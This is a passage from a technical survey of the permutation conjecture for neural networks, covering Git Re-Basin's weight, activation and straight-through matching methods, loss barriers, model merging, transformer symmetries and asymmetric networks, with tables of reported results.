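Trying every permutation is infeasible beyond very small layers, since 16 units already have about 2 × 10¹³ possible orders. They therefore tested the conjecture indirectly, by randomly reordering the units of one trained network to make many copies and measuring the barriers between the copies. A permutation can remove all of these barriers because the copies differ only in the order of their units. If independently trained networks also differ only by a permutation, the barriers between them should be similar to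 those between the copies. The barriers were similar across widths, depths and datasets, in tests on more than 3,000 trained networks.

Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, object that this would also happen if the conjecture were false. Training might produce several kinds of solution that no permutation can connect, and the barriers between them might be about as high as those between reordered copies of one network. The test shows that the barriers are similar, but not that a permutation can remove them.

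Entezari and colleagues also searched for permutations directly, using simulated annealing to lower the loss of the averaged network. The search hardly helped with five networks at once, but with two it clearly lowered the barrier on MNIST and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. For fully connected networks on MNIST, the barrier sometimes fell to zero, even with four hidden layers of 1,024 units. The search found no useful permutations for ResNet18 or VGG16, another deep image classifier.

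### The three methods of Git Re-Basin

Simulated annealing could take days. Ainsworth and colleagues proposed three more systematic methods, the fastest of which takes seconds.

**Activation matching** pairs units that respond similarly to the same data. For one hidden layer, let Z_A and Z_B hold the outputs of the units in networks A and B, with a row for each unit and a column for each training example. The method finds the permutation P that minimizes ‖Z_A − PZ_B‖², the sum of the squared differences. Reordering the rows of Z_B does not change its norm, so this is the same as maximizing the sum of the entries of Z_A Z_Bᵀ that P selects. Entry (i, j) scores the match between unit i of A and unit j of B. Pairing the units one to one to maximize this sum is a linear assignment problem, which standard algorithms solve exactly and quickly. Each layer can be matched separately.

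**Weight matching** needs no data. It searches for the permutations that minimize the squared distance between the weights of A and those of the permuted B. In the example above, the squared distance between the network and its swapped copy is 26, and undoing the swap reduces it to 0. With one hidden layer, this is again a linear assignment problem. With two, one permutation reorders the rows of the matrix between the hidden layers and another reorders its columns, so the best pairing in each layer depends on the pairing in the other. Ainsworth and colleagues proved that the problem is then NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient exact algorithm.

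Their approximation changes one layer at a time. Let Aₖ and Bₖ be the matrices of incoming weights of layer k in the two networks. If the permutations of the neighbouring layers are held fixed, the matching scores for layer k are the entries of

Aₖ Pₖ₋₁ Bₖᵀ + Aₖ₊₁ᵀ Pₖ₊₁ Bₖ₊₁.

The first product compares incoming weights, and the second compares outgoing weights. The algorithm solves this assignment problem, moves to another layer, and continues until nothing changes. It must stop because every change brings the networks closer and there are finitely many permutations, but the permutation it stops at may not be the best. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the merged network had an accuracy of 51% with repeated passes and about 7% with a single pass.

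The third method uses a **straight-through estimator** to minimize the loss at the midpoint directly. Permutations are discrete, so gradient descent cannot adjust them in small steps. The method therefore keeps a separate set of weights that can be adjusted freely. At each step it finds the permuted copy of B nearest to these weights, computes the gradient of the loss halfway between A and that copy, and applies the gradient to the free weights. This method gave the lowest barriers but took far more computation.

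### Results and a counterexample

All three methods brought the barrier to zero for fully connected networks on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, weight matching did the same for a much wider version of ResNet20, a small residual network, but a barrier remained at the usual width. For two standard ResNet50 networks on ImageNet, alignment lowered the barrier by 67%, but the merged network's accuracy was 51%, far below the roughly 76% that is normal for such networks. Ainsworth and colleagues suspect that wider networks would do better.

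Git Re-Basin also lists failures for networks early in training, VGG networks on MNIST, and ConvNeXt, an architecture with unusually few permutation symmetries. Even fully connected networks on MNIST failed with some learning rates, so success cannot follow from the architecture's symmetries alone.

In another experiment, Git Re-Basin split CIFAR-100, a set of pictures in 100 classes, into two skewed halves. One half had 20% of the examples from the first 50 classes and 80% from the last 50, and the second half had the rest. A ResNet20 was trained on each half, and the two were merged by weight matching. On the full test data, the merged network had a lower loss than either original, but not a higher accuracy. It was also better calibrated, meaning that its confidence was closer to how often it was right. It did worse than a network trained on all the data and than averaging the outputs of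 the two originals.

They also constructed two networks by hand that no permutation can connect. The task is to decide whether a point (x₁, x₂) in the square from −1 to 1 has x₁ < 0 and x₂ > 0. Each network has two hidden layers of two ReLU units. In network A, the first layer tests x₂ and the second tests x₁, while network B does this in the opposite order. On the square, both compute exactly

f(x) = −σ(x₁) − σ(−x₂),

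which is zero where the answer is yes and negative elsewhere. Network B has four possible orders of its units. For two of them, the midpoint network answers no everywhere, and for the other two it only checks whether x₂ ≥ x₁. Either way, it is wrong on a quarter of the square. Permutations act within layers, so they cannot move a test from one layer to another. The example does not refute the conjecture, since nobody has shown that SGD finds such pairs, but it shows that the restriction to SGD solutions is essential.

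### What alignment does to the averaged network

Part of the remaining barrier arises because averaging the weights of two networks reduces the variance of the hidden units' weighted sums. In the first layer, an averaged unit's weighted sum is the average of the sums in the two original units. If these two sums have equal variance and correlation ρ, their average has (1 + ρ)/2 times that variance, or three quarters of it when ρ = 0.5. If every layer reduced the variance this much, less than 6% would remain after ten layers.

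*From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) recounts that Jordan and colleagues showed the variance can collapse in this way even after alignment. They proposed a method called REPAIR, which rescales the merged network's activations to correct the collapse. The problem is especially severe in networks with batch normalization, which standardizes activations using stored means and variances that no longer fit after averaging. Ainsworth and colleagues recomputed these statistics for their ImageNet result, at the suggestion of Jordan's group. Some of the barrier in a naive average therefore comes from the scale of the activations, which no permutation could correct.

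Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2024), in *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching*, found that weight matching does not work by making the two networks nearly equal. They compared the measured barrier at the midpoint with a prediction from the slope and curvature of the loss at the two ends. This prediction should be accurate if the aligned networks are close together.

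| Network and data | Reduction in distance | Predicted barrier | Measured barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 6.6% | 2.96 | 0.04 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 7.0% | 7.52 | 0.17 |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 17.9% | 0.93 | −0.18 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 20.3% | 0.04 | −0.03 |

A negative value means that the loss at the midpoint is lower than the average loss at the two ends. These reductions in distance are small. If two weight vectors of equal length are at right angles, reducing the distance between them by 7% still leaves an angle of about 82°.

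Ito and colleagues explain the low barriers using the singular value decomposition, which writes each weight matrix as a sum of terms s·u·vᵀ. Each term takes the input's component along the direction v, multiplies it by the singular value s, and outputs the result in the direction u. Independently trained networks had nearly the same singular values in their hidden layers, and permutations cannot change these. Permutations can change the directions, and weight matching mainly aligns those with large singular values. The inputs to a hidden layer also lie mostly along these directions, so the merged layer keeps most of its function. The many directions with small singular values remain unaligned, which keeps the weights far apart. Activation matching behaved the same way.

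For ResNet20, the straight-through method left the distance between the networks unchanged and their main directions almost unaligned, yet the barrier was only 0.12. A low barrier therefore does not prove that the units of two networks correspond. The conjecture could be true even of networks that are not the same up to a permutation in any ordinary sense.

### More than two networks

Sharma and colleagues tested the strong version of the conjecture by aligning two networks to a third and measuring the barrier between the first two. The barrier fell as the networks became wider, but stayed much higher than when the two were aligned directly to each other. They concluded that earlier experiments supported only the weak version.

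When Ito and colleagues aligned two networks with a third, the barrier between those two was lower with weight matching than with the straight-through method. This fits their explanation, since networks whose main directions agree with those of a third should also agree with each other. The straight-through method chooses a permutation only for low loss at the midpoint between a network and the third, which doesn't ensure that the two aligned networks agree with each other.

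One can also search for all the permutations together. Crisostomi and colleagues did this in 2024, as described in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026), by extending weight matching to require cycle consistency, so that aligning A with B and then B with C agrees with aligning A with C directly. *Linear Mode Connectivity between Multiple Models modulo Permutation Symmetries* (Ito, Yamada and Kumagai, 2025) extended the straight-through method to several networks. The merged network had nearly the same test loss as the originals, and the barriers between all the permuted pairs were low. This is the best evidence so far for the strong version, although it comes from a search that optimizes the merged network's loss directly.

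Git Re-Basin merges several networks with MergeMany, which repeatedly aligns each network with the average of the others. Merging five MNIST networks this way gave a test loss of 0.07, compared with 0.11 to 0.15 for the individual networks, but accuracy fell slightly, from about 98.6% to 98.3%. In *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin*, Franke, Heinrich and colleagues (2025) used 1,600 fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10 and found that merging reduced accuracy far more than Ainsworth and colleagues had reported. MergeMany did much worse when they merged eight networks instead of four. They point out that the average of networks that are not yet aligned is a poor target for alignment. Merging the networks in pairs, and then merging the results in pairs, worked better but still reduced accuracy.

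Franke and colleagues used a third party's reimplementation, so differences in the code could explain part of the gap. Their networks also had hidden layers of at most 512 units, whereas the zero barrier on CIFAR-10 was found between greatly widened ResNets. The replication is a reason to be careful about using the method on networks of ordinary size, but it is weaker evidence against the conjecture, which is about wide networks.

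### Proofs and failed searches

Mathematicians have proved versions of the conjecture for networks with one hidden layer. Entezari and colleagues did so for ReLU networks with random, untrained weights. With enough units, each unit in one network has a close partner in the other, so after permutation the averaged network computes nearly the average of the two functions. For d inputs and h hidden units, the bound on the error shrinks like h^(−1/(2d+4)), up to logarithmic factors. This rate is extremely slow because close partners are rare in many dimensions. Halving the bound takes 256 times as many units with two inputs, and about 10⁴⁷³ times as many with the 784 pixels of an MNIST image.

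Ferbach, Goujaud and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport*, extended the result to trained networks. They worked in the mean-field regime, where the output is an average over very many units and the training steps are tiny. The units then evolve almost independently, so two trained networks are like two large samples from the same distribution, and their units can be paired off. This proves the weak version for pairs of sufficiently wide networks. The theorem, as stated, assumes a bounded activation, which excludes ReLU. For deep networks, they had to assume that the weights of different units are independent, which holds at the start of training but may not hold later.

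A much faster rate is possible when the data have a simple source. Zhan, Li and Wu (2025), in *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer that learn to imitate a fixed "teacher" network. For large widths m, the barrier after permutation shrinks at least as fast as 1/√m, whatever the number of inputs. Over the full range of widths, the barrier falls, rises and falls again as m grows, so a somewhat wider network can be harder to align. Experiments on MNIST and with more complex architectures showed a similar pattern.

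Nobody has proved a comparable theorem for deep networks after ordinary training, or refuted the conjecture for them. In *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) still describe it as a conjecture that experiments support in many settings.

Experiments could hardly refute the conjecture. A failed search may only mean that the algorithm missed a good permutation among a huge number of candidates. Checking every permutation is possible for small layers, but the conjecture does not cover narrow networks or specify how wide a network must be. A refutation would have to show that, at arbitrarily large widths, SGD produces pairs of networks with a substantial loss barrier under every permutation.

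Searches have missed permutations that exist. Ainsworth and colleagues could not connect networks early in training. Benzing, Schug and colleagues (2022), in *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them*, computed a permutation from the trained networks and found that it also connected the networks at their starting weights. Sharma and colleagues then applied the permutation from the end of training at every stage of training for VGG16 on CIFAR-10. The barrier in classification error stayed between 3% and 8% throughout, against about 70% for trained networks without alignment. Weight matching applied to the weights at each stage failed for roughly the first 80 passes through the data, because it depends on large weights that develop only later.

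## Merging models, and what permutations leave unexplained

Most model merging in practice involves no search for permutations, because people usually merge copies of a single pretrained network that they have fine-tuned (trained further) on different data. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains that these copies need no alignment because each hidden unit takes on a role during pretraining and keeps it during fine-tuning. If the pretrained network is the example 2 tanh(x) − tanh(3x), two separate fine-tuning runs might produce (1.2, 2), (3, −1) and (1, 2), (3, −0.8). Their average is (1.1, 2), (3, −0.9), which is close to both. Two networks trained independently from random weights do not have their hidden units in a matching order.

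Song and Zheng also bound the loss at the midpoint. If the curvature of the loss is at most c in every direction, the midpoint loss exceeds the average loss of the two ends by at most c‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²/8. Fine-tuning moves the weights only a little, so the bound is small for two fine-tuned copies of one ancestor. The bound does not imply that distant networks average badly.

The simplest way to merge models is to average their weights. For models fine-tuned on different tasks, a common choice is task arithmetic, which subtracts the pretrained weights θ₀ from each model's weights θᵢ and adds the scaled differences to θ₀, giving θ₀ + α Σ(θᵢ − θ₀). Methods such as TIES-Merging and DARE also discard part of each difference. According to Song and Zheng, merged models have reached top places on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models.

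### How training affects merging

Two networks trained from the same checkpoint don't always merge well. Zhang, Theus and colleagues (2025), in *How Does the Optimizer Implicitly Bias the Model Merging Loss Landscape?*, saved checkpoints while training a network, continued each checkpoint in two separate runs, and averaged the weights of the two resulting networks. The loss rose between the two networks when the runs separated early, but the average was better than either network when they separated late.

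The gain from merging depended on the randomness of the training steps. Zhang and colleagues measure this randomness by η/(B(1 − μ)), where η is the learning rate, B the number of examples in a batch, and μ the momentum, which sets how far earlier steps carry over into the next one. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, neither the learning rate nor the batch size alone predicted the gain. The results fell on similar curves when plotted against the combined quantity, rising to a peak and then declining. At a batch size of 128, a learning rate of 0.2 gave a median gain of 1.2 percentage points and a rate of 0.01 gave 0.2 points, although the single models were about 75% accurate in both cases.

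Higher learning rates also made the two runs' activations less alike. Merging apparently helps most when the networks keep a common layout but have learned somewhat different features.

The largest gain from merging does not always produce the best merged model. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the image model CLIP on satellite pictures, the highest learning rate produced the largest gain but the worst individual models. A moderate rate produced the best merged model.

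Noise also helped when networks were trained independently. After weight matching, the path between two ResNet18 networks was flatter if they had been trained with a higher learning rate.

### Wide networks that need no alignment

Independently trained networks can also average well without any alignment, if they are wide enough. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and two colleagues made standard networks 16 or 32 times wider, trained them from different random weights, and averaged pairs of them directly. The table gives the accuracy lost at the midpoint, in percentage points, as the mean and standard deviation over three merges.

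| Network and data | Width | Plain average | After weight matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 16× | 0.5 ± 0.2 | 0.0 ± 0.1 |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 16× | 2.5 ± 0.7 | 4.9 ± 4.4 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 16× | 1.3 ± 1.6 | 7.0 ± 3.7 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 32× | 2.7 ± 1.5 | 5.1 ± 2.9 |

Weight matching helped only on MNIST. Each row has only three merges, so only the VGG-11 result is reasonably clear evidence that matching did harm. Ainsworth and colleagues used weight matching to remove the barrier for a ResNet-20 of the same width, so the comparison probably depends on how the networks were trained. The more important result is that the plain average works at all.

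To see how it can work, let a_A and a_B be the activations of the first hidden layer in two networks, and W_A and W_B the weights of the next layer. Suppose that the averaged first layer outputs (a_A + a_B)/2. The next layer of the averaged network then computes

½(W_A + W_B) · ½(a_A + a_B) = ¼(W_A a_A + W_B a_B + W_A a_B + W_B a_A).

The last two terms are cross terms, in which one network's weights act on the other's activations. If each network's weights map the other's activations to zero, only ¼(W_A a_A + W_B a_B) remains, which is half the average of what the two networks compute separately. Apart from this factor of ½, the merged network acts as an ensemble, which averages the outputs of several models.

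If the units match perfectly, W_A = W_B and a_A = a_B, so all four terms are equal and the cross terms supply half of the output. The cross terms must therefore be large for merging by matching to work, but must vanish for the merged network to act as an ensemble.

Two ReLU networks, each with four hidden units and no output bias, give an exact example of the second kind. In network A only the first two hidden units have nonzero weights, and in network B only the last two. Because the active units of A and B don't overlap, averaging the networks halves every active unit's incoming and outgoing weights, so the merged network computes (f_A + f_B)/4.

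Each further layer halves the output again. With L layers and no rescaling in between, the merged output is 2^(1−L) times that of the ensemble, or 1/512 for ten layers. This doesn't change which class has the largest output, but the softmax, which turns outputs into probabilities, gives nearly equal probabilities when the outputs are very small, and so the loss is high. Ito's group corrected this by dividing the outputs by a constant, the softmax temperature, which they fitted on a fifth of the test images. On the remaining images, the loss barrier of the widest networks was then between 0.01 and 0.09.

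The argument assumed that averaging the inputs of a ReLU layer averages its outputs. For a single unit, this fails only if its weighted sums in the two networks have opposite signs. Even for random vectors in many dimensions, the output of the averaged inputs and the average of the outputs have a cosine similarity of about 0.93. The measured similarity in wide networks was higher, because most units were almost inactive and the same unit was rarely active in both networks. The cross terms also shrank as the width grew.

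Width alone is not enough for a small barrier. Most of these networks were trained with a weight decay of 0.003, which concentrates each layer's weights in few directions. With a weight decay of 0.0001, VGG-11 and ResNet-20 again had large barriers, and neither condition held.

Ito's group ruled out a chance match between the units of the wide networks. They put the units of one network in random order before averaging, which would have destroyed any match, and the merged networks remained accurate.

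### Permutations that keep networks apart

Few people would widen a network 16 times in order to merge it. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, by Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai, uses permutations to get the same effect in narrower networks. For each hidden layer, the method looks for the permutation P of network B's units that makes the cross terms small, by minimizing the average over inputs of

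‖W_A P a_B‖² + ‖W_B Pᵀ a_A‖².

A second version replaces the activations with the weights that produce them, so it needs no data. Reordering the units of the next layer doesn't change the size of the cross terms, so the method can treat each layer separately. But the objective is now quadratic in P, which makes the problem harder than the linear assignment problem in weight matching. The method searches over weighted averages of permutations by solving a series of linear assignment problems, then rounds the result to a single permutation.

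The table compares test accuracies in percent, averaged over three pairs of networks. The last two columns show the new method, first without data and then with data.

| Network and data | Originals | Plain average | Weight matching | Weights only | With activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 97.6 | 93.4 | 97.6 | 96.7 | 97.1 |
| VGG-11 (1×), CIFAR-10 | 86.7 | 60.9 | 80.4 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
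| ResNet-20 (16×), CIFAR-10 | 91.9 | 82.8 | 85.3 | 89.5 | 92.0 |
| VGG-11 (2×), CIFAR-100 | 65.6 | 37.9 | 54.2 | 65.0 | 64.6 |
| ResNet-20 (32×), CIFAR-100 | 74.5 | 61.4 | 61.4 | 70.2 | 73.2 |

VGG-11 at its normal width loses nothing. ResNet-20 still has to be much wider than usual, and weight matching remains better on MNIST.

If the cross terms vanish, one can also add the weights of the two networks instead of averaging them. The second layer then computes W_A a_A + W_B a_B, without the factor of ¼, and the output no longer shrinks with depth. Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai used addition to merge two ResNet-20s, one trained on five classes of CIFAR-10 and the other on the remaining five. Both had five outputs, so each output of the merged network stood for two classes, one from each set. This made the task easier than telling all ten classes apart. The merged network chose the right output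 for 83.25% of the test images, compared with 79.51% for an ensemble of the two originals.

They also merged a network trained on MNIST digits with one trained on the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST, and the merged network's outputs pointed in almost the same direction as the ensemble's. In all these merges of networks with different training data, weight matching did worse than plain averaging. Networks that have learned different classes are less likely to contain matching units, and pairing units that don't match makes their features interfere.

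The straight-through method had already produced low barriers without clearly matching units, and these merges show one way that can happen. The two networks barely interact, and a permutation can lower the barrier either by pairing their units or by separating them. Weight matching's earlier successes are still evidence of some correspondence between units, because that method pairs units with similar weights.

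### The larger symmetries of transformers

For transformers, the architecture behind current language models, permutations of units are only part of the symmetry. A transformer keeps a vector for each item of its input, called the residual stream, and every layer reads from this vector and adds to it. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, list the transformations that leave the function unchanged:

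- The feed-forward part of each layer is an ordinary network with one hidden layer, so its units can be permuted.
- An attention layer adds up the outputs of several attention heads, so the order of the heads is arbitrary. One can also split a head in two, like a hidden unit, by dividing its output weights.
- Inside a head, one can insert an invertible map and its inverse between the query and key matrices, as described earlier, and likewise between the value and output matrices.
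- The whole residual stream can be rotated or reflected.

The last symmetry exists because no activation function acts on the coordinates of the residual stream one by one. The only nonlinear operation on the stream is normalization. The simplest form, RMSNorm, divides a vector z by its root-mean-square size. An orthogonal matrix O (a rotation or reflection) preserves length, so RMSNorm(Oz) = O·RMSNorm(z). The network therefore computes the same function if O is applied to everything written into the stream and undone wherever a layer reads from it. The more common LayerNorm also subtracts the mean and rescales the coordinates, but these steps can be moved into the neighbouring weight matrices.

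Theus and colleagues extended weight matching to these symmetries. The best rotation for a given pair of weight matrices has a closed formula, and heads can be paired by comparing their query–key and value–output products. They then refined the result with "learned matching", which extends Git Re-Basin's straight-through method. It also adjusts the rotation to lower the task loss near the midpoint. They tested the methods on small vision transformers and a six-layer GPT-2-style language model trained on books.

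| Loss barrier | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | GPT-2 type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching, with rotation | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, permutations only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching, with rotation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Permutations alone left a clear barrier in all three cases. Allowing rotations removed it for the vision models but not for the language model, where a barrier of 0.41 remained. This means that the midpoint network gives the correct next word or word fragment about a third less probability, on a geometric average, than the original networks do.

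The transformations used in learned matching leave each network's function unchanged, so the zero barriers on test images do show that the two networks have equivalent copies with a low-loss line between them. But learned matching directly optimizes the quantity that defines the barrier, and it has many parameters to adjust. A rotation of a 256-dimensional stream, for example, has 256 × 255/2 = 32,640 parameters. The zero barriers are therefore weaker evidence that the features of the two networks correspond.

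Comparing the two stages gives better evidence. Learned matching hardly changed the permutations that weight matching had found without any data, and it made mostly small corrections to the rotation. When learned matching started without weight matching, a barrier remained after 15 passes through the data.

Zhang and colleagues applied the same methods to other small GPT-2 models, trained on Wikipedia text. Higher learning rates tended to lower the barrier, but no averaged model had a lower loss than the originals. Theus and colleagues leave tests on larger language models to future work. In practice, people mostly avoid the problem by merging large language models that share an ancestor.

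### Networks without permutation symmetry

Another way to find out what permutations explain is to build networks without permutation symmetry. Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024), in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, fixed some of the incoming weights of every hidden unit at random constants and trained only the rest. Each unit has a different pattern of fixed weights, so the units are no longer interchangeable. All training runs use the same patterns and constants.

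The asymmetric networks averaged well without alignment. For a ResNet of eight times the usual width on CIFAR-10, the loss barrier at the midpoint was 2.64 for standard networks, 0.51 after alignment with Git Re-Basin, and 0.03 for the asymmetric networks. At the usual width, the figures were 3.29, 2.04 and 0.93. But removing the symmetry did not make independent runs arrive at the same weights, and the asymmetric networks were often about as far apart in weight space as standard ones.

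Lim and colleagues suggest several reasons why their networks did better than aligned standard ones. Git Re-Basin may have missed the best permutations, other symmetries may matter, or the asymmetric networks may have other helpful properties. Their tuning results point to the last explanation. They proved that fixing weights at zero also removes the permutation symmetry, yet the method worked well only when the fixed weights were much larger than the trained ones, for instance with a standard deviation of 1 instead of about 0.03.

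Bürgin and colleagues tested this. With the fixed weights at zero, the barrier stayed high, and alignment lowered it about as much as in standard networks, so the units were still interchangeable in practice even though they were formally different.

The reason is that real inputs are correlated, so a unit that does not receive one pixel can often recover its value from others. Suppose two inputs always have the same value, and one unit receives only the first while another receives only the second. No permutation symmetry connects the two units, but on this data each can compute whatever the other can.

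According to Bürgin and colleagues, the important quantity is how much larger the weights must become for one unit to take over another's function, because weight decay favours smaller weights. Large fixed weights give every unit a different starting function, and two units can swap roles only if their trained weights make up the difference. This requires much larger trained weights if the data vary in many directions. If the data vary in only a few, the fixed weights of some units in a wide layer will compute almost the same function on the data, and these units can swap roles with little increase in their trained weights.

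Bürgin and colleagues checked this prediction with artificial data and layers of 64 units. They kept the fixed weights large and changed only the number of dimensions in which the data varied. With 2 dimensions, training accuracy was 46.4 percentage points lower at the midpoint than at the ends. The gap was 15.7 points with 8 dimensions and 6.1 with 32. Each figure comes from just two pairs of networks, but the gap shrinks steeply as the number of dimensions grows.

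Large fixed weights also limit what a network can learn. If they dominate, each unit stays close to the random function it started with. Bürgin and colleagues proved that such a two-layer ReLU network cannot approximate certain targets well. Some of the success of averaging asymmetric networks may therefore come from keeping all runs near the same random features rather than from removing the permutations.
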